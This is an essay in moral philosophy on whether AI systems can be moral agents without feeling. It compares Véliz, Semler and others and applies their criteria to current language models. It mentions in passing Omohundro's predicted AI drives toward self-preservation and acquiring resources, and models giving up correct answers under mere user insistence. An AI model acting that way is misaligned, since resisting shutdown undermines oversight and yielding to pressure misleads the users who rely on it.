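A functionalist could go further and deny that regret is like rain. Perhaps regret is just a state that makes one dwell on what one did, try to repair the damage and avoid doing it again. A machine with all of those dispositions would really regret its mistakes, and its apology would be real too. Arkin's guilt variable does only the last of these, by switching off weapons, so it falls well short even on this view. Others will say that a machine could have all of these dispositions and still not feel the pain of regret.

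## The view that a system that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent

Some philosophers think that a machine that felt nothing would not be a moral agent, even if it apologised, made amends and avoided repeating its mistake. Véliz (2021) gives the fullest defence of this view in *Moral zombies*. She adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, where a "zombie" is an exact physical copy of a person that behaves just like the person but has no experiences. It would complain about the cold, for example, without feeling cold. Philosophers invented zombies to challenge physicalism, the theory that everything is physical. They argue that if such a copy is possible, consciousness must be something more than the body.

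Véliz's moral zombie does everything people do in moral life. It gives to charity and protects vulnerable people, and it can insult and betray them, but it never feels empathy, guilt or shame. She accepts that we can imagine such a creature but denies that we can coherently think of it as a moral agent.

### The moral zombies argument

Véliz doesn't set out her argument in steps, but it comes to something like this:

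1. A moral agent governs itself by responding to moral reasons, and is answerable to others for what it does.
2. To respond to a moral reason, a being must understand why it matters and care about it.
3. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand what it means to hurt or help someone.
4. Only a being that can feel can value or care about anything.
5. So a being that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent.
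6. Moral zombies feel nothing by definition, and there is no good evidence that today's algorithms feel anything.
7. So moral zombies are not moral agents and, as far as we can tell, neither are today's algorithms.

The zombie is a useful test case because it behaves as well as we do, so if it fails to be a moral agent, clumsy programming is not the reason. But imagining one does not prove much, because a functionalist will consider the same creature a moral agent. The argument therefore depends on its premises about understanding and caring.

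Véliz approaches self-government through the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's list of eight meanings of "autonomy", but thinks most of them are poor tests of moral agency. A tornado moves without help and a chess computer works out its own moves, but neither is a moral agent. Someone who distrusts her own convictions and copies other people is inauthentic, but she is still a moral agent. So is a calm person who one day screams at a partner and doesn't recognise himself in it. Véliz keeps two meanings, self-government and responsiveness to reasons, and treats them together because a being that cannot understand reasons cannot govern itself in a morally relevant way.

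Véliz's best example is a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. A kind neighbour making the same offer would see the strain on the person's arms as a reason to help. The robot, she says, is only following an instruction. It has no wish to relieve anyone's arms and no idea what aching arms feel like, and it can't reflect on what small favours do for a community.

Véliz's other examples concern a system's purpose. Some American for-profit colleges sell expensive, low-quality courses and use algorithms to find customers in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. These algorithms never wonder whether it is right to prey on such people, and they can't quit for more ethical work. A killer robot can't become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its actions. Véliz says we can't persuade an algorithm and can only programme it.

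These examples describe things that algorithms can't *do*, but a moral zombie could do all of them. It could resign from the college and write a convincing letter explaining why. Chatbots have also weakened the point since 2021, because a user can often change a chatbot's verdict by giving it a reason, at least for the rest of the conversation. The case for requiring feeling therefore has to rest on the zombie thought experiment. Véliz imagines a zombie standing on someone's foot. The person asks it to move because it is hurting them, and it moves. She doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is really responding to the reason the person gave.

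Véliz thinks responsibility matters even more than autonomy to moral agency, since we usually ask whether an algorithm is a moral agent because we want to know who should answer for a harm. We blame people for ill will or for caring too little, and she argues that a being without feelings can have neither good will nor ill will. She therefore rejects Floridi and Sanders's idea that a program could be a moral agent, and accountable for harm, without being responsible for it. In her view, calling something a moral agent means that it can deserve praise or blame.

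Véliz concludes that people are fully responsible for the tools they make and use, but this does not follow just from the fact that a machine is not a moral agent. Someone who agrees with her about machines could also agree with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon killed a civilian, it might be unfair to blame anyone, including the commander and the programmers.

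### What feeling is supposed to add

Véliz compares sentience to an internal laboratory in which we imagine what might happen before we act. The thought of injuring someone makes us flinch because we remember what pain is like, and the thought of making a loved one happy makes us smile. We learn from these feelings what is at stake, and they move us to act.

Véliz thinks the "values" stored by a system that felt nothing would only be items on a list, perhaps with a number for each one's weight. She follows Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move us to act morally without some passion. Misselhorn also starts from Hume, but she thinks a robot vacuum cleaner's quasi-desire to spare ladybirds can function as a desire without any feeling. They disagree about whether such an unfelt state is enough for acting on a moral reason.

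### Véliz's replies to three objections

A functionalist will object that acting like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. Véliz replies that machines may never match human moral judgement, because ethics doesn't reduce to a set of rules. A programmer might treat frowns and tears as a stand-in for suffering and tell a robot not to cause them. But vaccinating a child is right even though it often causes tears. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, and then more exceptions, but the robot's goal will still be to avoid causing frowns and tears rather than suffering.

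This is a serious problem for any robot that relies on an emotion detector to decide what to do. But it doesn't show that feelings would solve it. A parent who keenly feels the child's distress may want to leave the clinic, and may stay only because they know what the vaccine is for.

Véliz's more important reply is that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people behind them may escape responsibility and become reckless. She adds that punishing the robot instead would be only for show, because a prison cell punishes only someone who values freedom. Her concern about recklessness is reasonable, but a claim can have harmful effects and still be true. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes and should be able to respond appropriately when people blame them. Arkin's military robot already does this in a crude way, since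 an operator's criticism raises its guilt number. Véliz could welcome this feature and call it correction rather than punishment.

The second objection is that advanced AI systems may have something like motives. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that they would develop "drives" to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. Véliz thinks the word is misleading because hunger drives people by the way it feels, whereas an AI system's "drive" is only a means to whatever goal its designers gave it.

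The third objection is that algorithms can't change their line of work because they are not yet intelligent enough. Véliz answers that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least switch itself off in protest. She also cites the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and notes that psychopaths can be intelligent without feeling guilt. These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence is enough for moral agency, but they leave open whether a very intelligent system with good goals would also need feelings.

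### Other routes to a similar conclusion

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma argues that moral agency requires consciousness, rather than the capacity for pleasure and pain in particular. His conditions for moral agency reduce to two. An agent must be able to choose freely, which someone made uncontrollably angry by a drug cannot do, and must know right from wrong, which involves having moral concepts as well as applying rules.

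Himma admits that neither condition mentions consciousness, but he thinks both presuppose it, since free choice involves conscious deliberation. He adds that it makes sense to praise or punish only beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. His claim about moral knowledge is the easiest to challenge because language models can already apply moral rules in many clear cases. He would have to show that they lack the concepts they appear to use.

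Himma's view and Véliz's would differ on whether some imaginary beings are moral agents. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, asks whether the moral importance of consciousness depends on pleasant and unpleasant experience. A "Vulcan", named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, is conscious but has no such experience. It could deliberate consciously and so might meet Himma's two conditions, although it could never feel ashamed. On Véliz's view, it would fail to be a moral agent for the same reason a zombie does.

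Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who write about autonomous weapons, hold that an agent must act for the right reasons. They describe a racist soldier who fights in a just war and kills only legitimate targets, but does so out of hatred. Most of us would be uneasy about him, and more uneasy about a government that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy. Purves and his colleagues argue that a robot, although it hates no one, can't act for good reasons either, because treating something as a reason requires a mental attitude, such as a belief-like state, that machines don't have.

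They think the robots' lack of good reasons always counts against using autonomous weapons, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for example if robots made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Their argument is less directly about feeling than Véliz's. If a belief-like attitude is enough for acting on a reason, one would need a further argument to show that a machine can't have that attitude without consciousness.

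Raffaele Rodogno concludes that robots can't be moral agents as long as they lack the psychological and biological basis of human moral practices, in which emotions such as guilt and indignation play a large part. His conclusion is conditional, and it leaves room for a functionalist to ask whether guilt has to be felt or only has to play the right part in what an agent does.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that ethics is personal in a way that mathematics and engineering are not. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. Otherwise Zack will probably live another ten years, with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that can predict what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

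Sparrow considers this a caricature of moral reasoning. Nobody would call Adam shallow for using an app to work out his mortgage payments or trusting a good mechanic, because anyone with the right skills could solve those problems for him. But the decision about Zack belongs to Adam, and if he later regrets it, he can't take comfort in having followed the best advice available.

Sparrow also thinks the force of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. Anyone can explain a theory, but the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice and learned from it. We judge their sincerity partly by their face and manner. He therefore thinks a moral adviser needs a life history as well as the right answers, and he expects machines to offer only a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics.

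The story of Adam shows that he should not hand over his decision, but it shows less about the adviser. Adam would be just as shallow if he telephoned a panel of human ethicists and obeyed them without thinking, yet the ethicists would still be moral agents. The point about life histories is a better reason to doubt machines. Even so, a sheltered teenager can sometimes see that a friend is behaving cruelly, and we can take that judgement seriously without knowing much about the teenager's life.

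### Labelling fear and calculating guilt

When the Hokkaido program finds words for fear near a mention of killing, any fear belonged to the people who wrote the sentences. A frightened person could use the wrong word for fear and still want to run away. But if a programmer accidentally swapped the labels "fear" and "joy" in the program's dictionary, the program would treat the same sentences as evidence that people enjoy killings, with no way to detect the mistake.

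On Véliz's view, the program therefore has evidence that killing frightens people but does not understand why that matters. Purves and his colleagues could add that even when the program answers "bad", it does so because of a count of words, not because of the victim's death. This criticism is fair, though the program's designers could accept most of it, since they presented the first version as an adviser, not a moral agent.

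Arkin's guilt variable is harder to dismiss because it can switch off the robot's weapons. Still, the robot almost exactly fits Véliz's description of a list with numbers. A designer could make unexpected damage to buildings count for more than unexpected civilian deaths, and the robot would apply the new ranking just as it had applied the old one.

The robot also does not stop for the right reason. If a soldier kills two civilians and his commander then locks away his rifle, the soldier deserves no credit for not killing a third. The adaptor locks the robot's weapons in much the same way. Arkin and colleagues would probably agree, since they say "guilt" is only the name of a variable.

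### Must you have felt pain to understand harm?

Véliz says that a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, but need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain.

This is sensible, but it means that understanding a pain one has not felt depends heavily on imagination and testimony. A man has to start from his own experience of, say, toothache and cramp, and add what women tell him about labour. Véliz needs to explain why he must start from some experience of his own instead of relying on testimony alone. Her best answer is that without any such experience he would not know what the women were talking about. He could repeat that labour is worse than toothache, but neither would mean anything to him.

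Even so, physical pain can't be the requirement, because some people are born unable to feel it, and it would be strange to say that they can't understand why breaking someone's arm is wrong. They can feel grief, fear and humiliation, so they know what it is to suffer. Véliz's premise is more plausible if it requires some experience of suffering rather than physical pain.

Many wrongs also cause no suffering. If you read a friend's diary and she never finds out, you have wronged her without hurting her. A clerk who secretly alters a few votes wrongs the voters in the same way. Remembering what pain feels like doesn't help much in seeing why these acts are wrong. Véliz can reply that such acts matter only to someone who cares about privacy or fairness. That may be right, but her argument would then depend mainly on caring rather than on understanding pain.

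### Does caring have to be felt?

We often care about things without feeling anything at the time. A father still cares about his daughter when he is asleep, and a donor can care about a charity without thinking about it for months. Véliz can accept this by treating caring as partly a readiness to feel. The father would be terrified if his daughter went missing, whereas a zombie would search for her all night, as he would, without ever being afraid.

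Véliz quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who says that without emotional investment "all options are on an equal footing". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a satnav feels nothing but still ranks routes and reliably recommends the shorter one. But the result doesn't seem to matter to the satnav, which loses nothing if the driver takes a longer road.

In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that an agent could be autonomous without being a "welfare subject", a being whose life can go well or badly for it. If he is right, a machine could have its own goals and standards even if nothing could make it better or worse off. Véliz would doubt that such a machine had endorsed its standards, because she thinks endorsing something involves feeling approval of it. But we sometimes endorse a principle reluctantly, as when we accept that we owe money to someone we dislike. We may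 feel no approval and only recognise that we have no good argument against paying.

Philosophers also disagree about whether *responsibility* requires feeling. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, discusses Neil Levy's view that it requires only access consciousness, and that the felt quality of experience is therefore irrelevant. Madva disagrees, for ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific reasons. Levy's view is awkward for Véliz because she cites his work to support her claim that psychopaths are not full moral agents, yet his view of consciousness would not excuse a zombie that knew what it was doing.

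### An objection from companies

A French-language critique of Véliz accepts that her argument is valid but denies that moral agents must be sentient. The critic's counterexample is groups. A company or a state has no feelings beyond those of its members, yet we say it wants things and blame it for financing environmental destruction or supporting crimes against humanity. If groups can be moral agents without sentience, perhaps algorithms can too.

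To defend this, the critic relies on interpretivism, the view that something has beliefs and intentions if we can make sense of its behaviour by attributing them to it. For example, we can explain what a philosophy department does by saying that it wants to attract good researchers, without looking for a mind that belongs to it. The critic adds that beliefs and intentions do not seem to need phenomenal consciousness. There may be something it is like to see a blue sky, but it is less clear that there is anything it is like to believe that Berlin is the capital of Argentina.

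The obvious reply is that a group acts only through its members, who do have feelings. The critic considers several theories that explain groups through their members. On the simplest, a group believes something if most of its members believe it. But members can share a belief without telling each other, and a small minority can impose its view on everyone else, so the majority's belief may not always be the group's. The critic thinks interpretivism avoids these difficulties by treating the group itself as the agent.

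The case of companies is a good objection to the claim that every moral agent must *itself* be sentient. When a ferry sinks because several departments each followed a poor procedure, it may be right to blame the company even if no employee did anything very wrong. Véliz would have to say either that this blame is a loose way of talking about people or that companies are an exception.

The argument is weaker when applied to algorithms. The directors of the ferry company can understand what it is to drown, feel ashamed and persuade the company to change. If we took away every person and left only the rule book, there would be little point in blaming it, and an algorithm on its own is more like the rule book. The critic also thinks it is enough to act *in accordance with* a moral reason, provided that a rational observer can interpret the act that way. Kant's shopkeeper meets that standard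 when he gives correct change only to protect his reputation. Véliz and Purves require more, so the critic needs to argue that they are wrong to require it.

Other recent work challenges the same premise without relying on groups. Jen Semler argues that moral agency is possible without consciousness. Formosa and colleagues have doubts about present systems but do not rule out that future ones could have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness.

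### Do present systems feel nothing?

Véliz admits that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but notes that she can't prove it about rocks either. She sees too little evidence of sentience in either and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an algorithm is sentient. She also suspects that feeling may require a living body, since a racing heart and sweating skin are part of human emotion.

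This view is strong when applied to the Hokkaido program, which counts words from a list, but less secure for the most complex AI systems. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, report that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient. Sebo and Long (2023), in *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030*, argue that some systems will have a non-negligible chance of being conscious by 2030. Techno-Science's *Conscious AI* reports a Cambridge philosopher's view that agnosticism is the only justifiable position, because we know too little about consciousness and may never have a reliable test for it in machines.

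If the agnostics are right, Véliz's other premises show only that we can't know an advanced system is a moral agent unless we know that it feels. They don't show that it isn't one. Sebo and Long think a non-negligible chance that a system is conscious gives us a duty to consider its interests. But that chance would not justify blaming the system for a death, just as a small chance that someone committed a crime does not justify convicting them.

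Véliz claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, so a sentient system might still not be a moral agent. A dog, for example, can suffer without being responsible for what it does. If Véliz is right, anyone who wants to build a machine that is a moral agent must build one that can suffer. She also assumes that every moral agent is a moral patient, which means that the machine's makers could wrong it. They would have to ask whether it was acceptable to create it for work that it might have good reason to refuse.

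## The view that moral agency needs reasons and understanding but not feeling

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Jen Semler, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, argues that a machine could be a moral agent even if it could not feel anything. Semler imagines engineers who ask philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any ability except phenomenal consciousness. Semler thinks the project could succeed, at least in principle.

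Semler reaches this conclusion even though she sets a high standard for moral agency. She finds Floridi and Sanders's definition highly revisionary, and her own robot must be able to act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. It must also have access consciousness, because it could not act on information unavailable to its reasoning. Semler examines four capacities that demanding accounts of moral agency usually include: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that a being could have each of them without experience.

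Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), also contains a version of the argument. Her supervisors were Véliz, whose requirement of sentience she rejects, and Alison Hills, whose account of moral understanding she uses.

### Intentional action

Kicking someone is an action, whereas the jerk of a leg when a doctor taps the knee is mere behaviour. On the standard theory of action, the difference is that an intentional action is caused in the right way by mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, so the robot needs such states to act intentionally.

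Semler argues that a being need not feel its beliefs, desires or intentions. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief need not feel like anything. The most popular theories define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role, and none requires experience. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. Intending to do something mostly consists of having a plan to do it.

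Desire is the hardest of these, because some philosophers think that wanting something involves enjoying or looking forward to getting it. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't also be the desire, since causes are distinct from their effects. But someone could say that a desire is a readiness to feel pleasure, which exists before the pleasure does. Her argument is stronger when it relies on the common view that a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action.

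A more serious objection is that all Semler's examples are unfelt states in people who can feel. The philosopher John Searle argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only if its owner could in principle become conscious of it. If he was right, the robot's states might resemble beliefs without being beliefs. Semler answers a simpler objection, that only *conscious* intentional actions make someone a genuine source of moral action. She points out that this might disqualify much of what people do, such as braking while their mind is on something else. But a driver could turn her attention to the brake, so the mental states behind her braking would still meet Searle's condition. Semler's first step therefore depends on theories of mind that define beliefs and desires without reference to experience. These theories are popular, but philosophers still dispute them.

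### Moral concepts

According to Semler, toddlers act intentionally but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. She sets a fairly high standard for having a concept, which roughly means being able to use it accurately. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A moral agent should also be able to distinguish moral rules from conventions, for example by seeing that breaking a promise is a different kind of fault from shaking hands with the left hand.

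Pain is a difficult case, because the feeling seems to be most of the concept. Semler says we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when thinking about other people's pain. A robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would not know what pain feels like, but she thinks it would know enough to work out its obligations.

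Rodogno, who ties moral agency to emotions such as guilt, compares the concept of moral wrongness to that of red. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but he thinks she could not grasp why some colours calm people, because that depends on how the colours look. Similarly, he thinks someone without moral emotions would not fully grasp "morally wrong". Semler replies that the blind woman still has the concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people, and might work out for herself that red suggests anger because of its association with fire and blood.

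Semler seems to be right about the blind woman, but the woman learned her colours from people who can see. If nobody had ever seen anything, there would have been no reason for a device that sorted light frequencies to divide red from orange where we do. A society of robots without feelings might likewise never have needed a concept of cruelty. Semler's robot could still learn that concept from us and use it correctly, much as the blind woman can use her device to pick out ripe tomatoes.

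### Responsiveness to moral reasons

Semler divides this capacity into three parts. An agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons, and be able to change its decision because of them. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt no one. He might notice the risk to the bystander without counting it against the short route. Or he might be convinced that pain counts against an action but be so bad at reading faces that he often fails to notice it. The third part, which philosophers call regulative control, is the ability to decide differently if the reasons were different. For example, someone dividing money between two people should change the split after learning that one had stolen from the other.

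Feelings help people with all of this, but Semler thinks it can be done without them. We can recognise a violation of someone's rights from a written description without feeling anything. A robot could believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help for that reason. Purves and his colleagues have also argued that machines can't make moral judgements because nobody can reduce morality to rules. Semler answers that this is a problem with programming machines to follow rules, which her robot need not do, and not with their lack of consciousness.

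Véliz objects that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of its reasons. Semler accepts that people often do, but says this doesn't show that every agent must. Feelings also mislead us. Self-interest can make the right choice feel wrong, and sometimes we have to act against a strong feeling because we have thought the matter through. If we learned that someone had made many sensible moral decisions without any influence from feelings, we would not conclude that she had been ignoring reasons.

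This is her most convincing reply because it concerns cases we know. Most of us have kept a promise while feeling only annoyed about it. A defender of Véliz could say that such a person relies on a habit that earlier feelings produced. That may be how people become responsive to reasons, but it leaves open whether something could become responsive in another way.

### Moral understanding

Someone could respond to moral reasons by following a very good set of instructions and still have no idea why they were good. Semler therefore adds understanding as a separate requirement and takes her account of it from Hills, who lists six abilities. Take the judgement that it is wrong to read a friend's diary because doing so invades her privacy. A person who understands this can:

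- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude that it is wrong from the fact that it invades her privacy;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as reading her text messages;
- give the right reason when told only that reading the diary is wrong;
- give the right reason in the similar case too.

These are abilities to reason and explain, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires experience. She also gives examples of people who understand wrongs they have never suffered. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters morally that another person is one. We can't imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but we understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

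However, all these people have felt *something*, and Véliz requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain. Semler admits that nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. But she argues that a small amount of experience explains less than it seems to. A woman who has sometimes been sad would be wrong to assume that this lets her understand depression, and a depressed friend could fairly criticise her for assuming it. So her own sadness can't be the source of her understanding of what her friend is going through. Semler then asks Véliz's side to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how feeling a little pain could help anyone understand the rest of morality.

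The example shows that sadness is not enough for understanding depression, but sadness may still help. A woman who had been sad and had also listened carefully to her friend might understand more than someone who had only listened. Semler's challenge is still fair, and Véliz's side needs to say what a being with all six abilities would get wrong, or fail to grasp, because it had never felt anything.

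### Motivation, and the charge of changing the subject

One objection is that a robot might have all four capacities and still do nothing, because it was not motivated to act morally. Semler replies that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the theory that people always act for their own benefit, often understood as their own pleasure. If people can do something simply because it is right, or for someone else's sake, pleasure is not the only possible motive. A nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off. It might even have more unselfish desires than selfish ones, since satisfying the selfish ones would give it no pleasure.

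Semler's rejection of egoism doesn't quite show that moral agency can do without feeling. A father who runs into the road after his daughter is not trying to make himself feel better, but his fear for her may still be what makes him run. Feeling could therefore be necessary for motivation even when it isn't the goal. Semler's conclusion rests instead on her claim that a desire can move an agent without being felt, on which she agrees with Misselhorn and disagrees with Véliz.

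Critics may also say that what Semler describes isn't a true moral agent. She asks them to imagine a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that what it did was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She can't see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. But she expects some philosophers to disagree, because emotions are central to theories of responsibility such as P. F. Strawson's and David Shoemaker's.

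She offers a bold and a modest reading of her conclusion. The bold one is that the engineers' robot would meet the standards for moral agency, and the modest one is that she has shifted the burden of proof to people who think consciousness is necessary. Her arguments support the modest reading better, because they show that we can describe each of the four capacities without mentioning experience, but not that something without experience could have all four.

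### Companies as agents without feelings

As the French-language critic of Véliz pointed out, companies may already be moral agents without having feelings of their own. The best-known defence of this idea comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that some organised groups have beliefs and intentions of their own. Voting can show how this might happen. Suppose a company withdraws a heater from sale only if it is dangerous, cannot be repaired, and the company can afford the loss. Three directors vote on each point:

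| | Is it dangerous? | Is it beyond repair? | Is the loss affordable? | Withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The company, by majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

The company decides to withdraw the heater although every director thinks it should not. The more accurate explanation is that the company judged the heater dangerous and acted on its policy, since it would be false to say that the directors wanted to withdraw it. List thinks we need such explanations to make sense of what some groups do. Sceptics reply that we could explain everything by describing what each person did, including agreeing to follow the procedure.

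Even if List and Pettit are right, companies remain an imperfect precedent for machines because their members are conscious, as in the ferry company's case. Semler recognises this and doesn't rest her argument on companies.

The heater example suggests that an agent can hold a view that no conscious being holds, but it doesn't show that an agent could manage without conscious beings altogether. Semler has to rely on her argument about the four capacities to show that.

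### Why Semler does not count present systems

In *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026), an interview recorded in November 2025, Semler says that no existing AI system is "even close" to being a moral agent, even though she thinks moral agents need not be conscious. She says the only way she knows to make one is to have a child and raise it.

In her thesis, Semler accepts interpretivism for the sake of argument, as long as attributing beliefs and desires to something really helps to explain what it does. This condition excludes volcanoes, because saying that a volcano wants to erupt doesn't help anyone predict an eruption. Semler thinks it excludes chatbots too, and borrows an example from Murray Shanahan and his colleagues. In twenty questions, a person chooses an object at the start and answers accordingly, but a chatbot may not choose one at all. If the user asks it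 to regenerate its final answer, it can name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. An explanation based on what the chatbot "had in mind" would therefore be wrong.

She also cites experiments in which language models had to decode messages written in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The models did better when the decoded message was a common sentence than when it was a grammatical but unusual one. Their training to predict likely text explains this more easily than any beliefs about the cipher would.

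Semler's argument about moral reasons is more general. She imagines a man who avoids telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason is not a moral one. She thinks all of a chatbot's reasons are like this. It refuses to produce sexist text because its training rewarded answers that people rated highly, and if the raters had preferred sexist answers, it would have learned to give those.

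This argument moves too easily from how a chatbot acquired a habit to its reason for acting now. Natural selection probably explains why parents care for their children, but a mother who sits up with a sick child isn't doing it to spread her genes. A chatbot doesn't normally receive reward during a conversation, so although reward explains how it came to refuse, reward isn't obviously its aim when it refuses. The man with the joke is different, because he is thinking about the women's reaction at the time. Semler also warns against assuming that a low-level description rules out a higher-level one. A piano still produces harmony even though it can be described as hammers hitting strings.

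Semler's point about children is stronger. Children also learn from praise and scolding, but they later become able to reflect critically on the principles they were taught. She doubts that pattern recognition combined with human feedback could give a machine that ability.

Most of her experimental evidence comes from systems released in 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1. Some models in those studies gave up correct answers when a user objected with a bad argument, and some failed at simple two-step problems. Models have since become much better at long chains of reasoning, so these results are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Chatbots that can keep private notes could also solve the problem with the game of twenty questions by writing down their choice. But her argument about training doesn't depend on test scores.

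### The four capacities applied

Only the middle column of the table below reports Semler's own verdicts. The other two apply her criteria to systems her thesis doesn't assess.

| Capacity | Hokkaido program | Chatbots of 2023–24, according to Semler | Language models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | No. It has no goals or plans | No. Attributing beliefs to them explains too little | Doubtful, but more plausible for systems that pursue a goal through a long task |
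| Moral concepts | No. It matches phrases | Doubtful, though she sees no barrier in principle | Probably, if using a concept accurately is enough |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | No. It responds to word counts | Rudimentary. They notice some moral features but follow human preferences | Partial. Relevant facts change their verdicts, but so can irrelevant pressure |
| Moral understanding | No | No | Unclear. They show most of Hills's abilities in writing |

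The Hokkaido program will give a verdict on almost any phrase, so its failure with concepts is easy to miss. Its verdict on "preventing a war" doesn't depend on its verdict on "causing a war", but a person who understood both phrases would see that if one is terrible, the other is probably good. Semler has this kind of connection in mind when she says that someone who can think about cute dogs and scary cats should also be able to think about scary dogs and cute cats.

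The program also works only when somebody types in an act. Semler thinks a moral agent must notice moral features while it is doing something else, as when a programmer realises that the code a customer has ordered is for breaking into a website. She criticises MedEthEx, the Andersons' medical adviser, on similar grounds, because it is sensitive to only three duties, and only when somebody enters them in the right form. But because it represents those duties, it comes closer to responding to moral reasons than a program that counts words for anger.

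Current language models are harder to judge. If a user says that a friend lied to his dying mother, a good model will ask what he lied about and whether she wanted to know the truth. It can explain why the answers matter and apply the same considerations to a lie told to an employer. In its written answers, then, the model does most of what Hills requires. But if it reverses its verdict when the user just repeats "I don't agree", that counts against its regulative control, because the user has given it no new reason. People also give in to pressure, and we still treat them as moral agents. We would need to know how often a model gives in, and whether it can tell a good argument from mere insistence.

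The greatest uncertainty is about intentional action, on which the rest of Semler's account depends. If a language model has no beliefs or desires, it is not yet a moral agent, however well it uses moral concepts. An assistant that works on a task for hours, keeps notes and changes its plan when something fails is at least a better candidate for intentional action than a chatbot that starts afresh with every conversation.

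### Decisions that might still need a human being

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, considers whether we would have any reason to prefer a human decision-maker to a nonconscious artificial moral agent that reasoned about ethics as well as a good human being. She calls the view that we would have no such reason "Indifference". It has some appeal, since nobody has reason to prefer one of two equally good human doctors, and preferring a human to an equally good machine might seem like prejudice in favour of our own species.

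Semler rejects Indifference because of two differences between people and these machines. The first, which she calls the moral status asymmetry, is that people are moral patients, whereas she assumes that a being without consciousness is not. The second, the affective asymmetry, is that people feel emotions, whereas the machine would have at most their functional equivalents, such as a readiness to make amends. These differences matter because some decisions require more than good judgement, though neither makes the machine a worse judge of what is right.

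Her thesis applies this to several cases. In one, a mechanic has to decide whether to let a customer with a sick cat jump the queue. The customer needs someone who will weigh her request fairly, and an artificial moral agent could do that. But when a military commander decides whether to send a soldier on a dangerous mission, Semler thinks that soldiers need to share a sense of being in it together with their commander, and that the commander should have to live with the decision. In medicine, she thinks a machine might be fine for a single screening, but a patient who needs years of treatment may reasonably want a doctor who can feel the gravity of the situation.

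Semler is firmest about juries, because a defendant is supposed to face a jury of peers and an artificial juror could never be in the defendant's place. An opponent might point out that a jury is a group agent with no consciousness of its own. Semler answers that its members are conscious, and that she wants to keep their role for human beings.

The affective asymmetry also matters for blame. The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that companies can have something that works like guilt. If a company spills oil, it can accept responsibility, pay for the damage and change the practice that caused it. Semler agrees that this gives us much of what we want from the guilty. But she thinks we also want someone to feel bad about the spill, which neither a company nor an unfeeling machine can do.

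This may prove less than Semler hopes, because some human commanders feel very little when their soldiers die, and armies do not usually remove them for it. She could reply that we can at least expect a human commander to feel remorse and criticise one who doesn't, whereas it would be pointless to expect remorse of a machine. Whether that is reason enough to choose the human surely depends on how well each makes decisions. Her examples assume that the human and the machine are equally competent, but armies and hospitals will seldom have such an even choice. If the machine lost fewer soldiers, many soldiers' families would probably prefer it.

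The moral status asymmetry has stranger consequences. Semler accepts that people could destroy an artificial moral agent whenever it did wrong. They could even punish it for something it had not done, if doing so were useful. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that such an agent can deserve praise and blame. We think it unfair to convict a dead man of a murder he did not commit, even though the verdict can't hurt him. We may object because he had interests while he was alive, but part of the unfairness seems to be that he didn't do it, which would also be true of the machine.

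Semler makes a separate argument about present systems, which she does not consider moral agents at all. Sentencing someone is an action that a judge performs for reasons. If the judge leaves the decision to an algorithm, Semler thinks, something that should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour, even if the sentence is the same. She concludes that delegating high-stakes moral decisions in this way is wrong.

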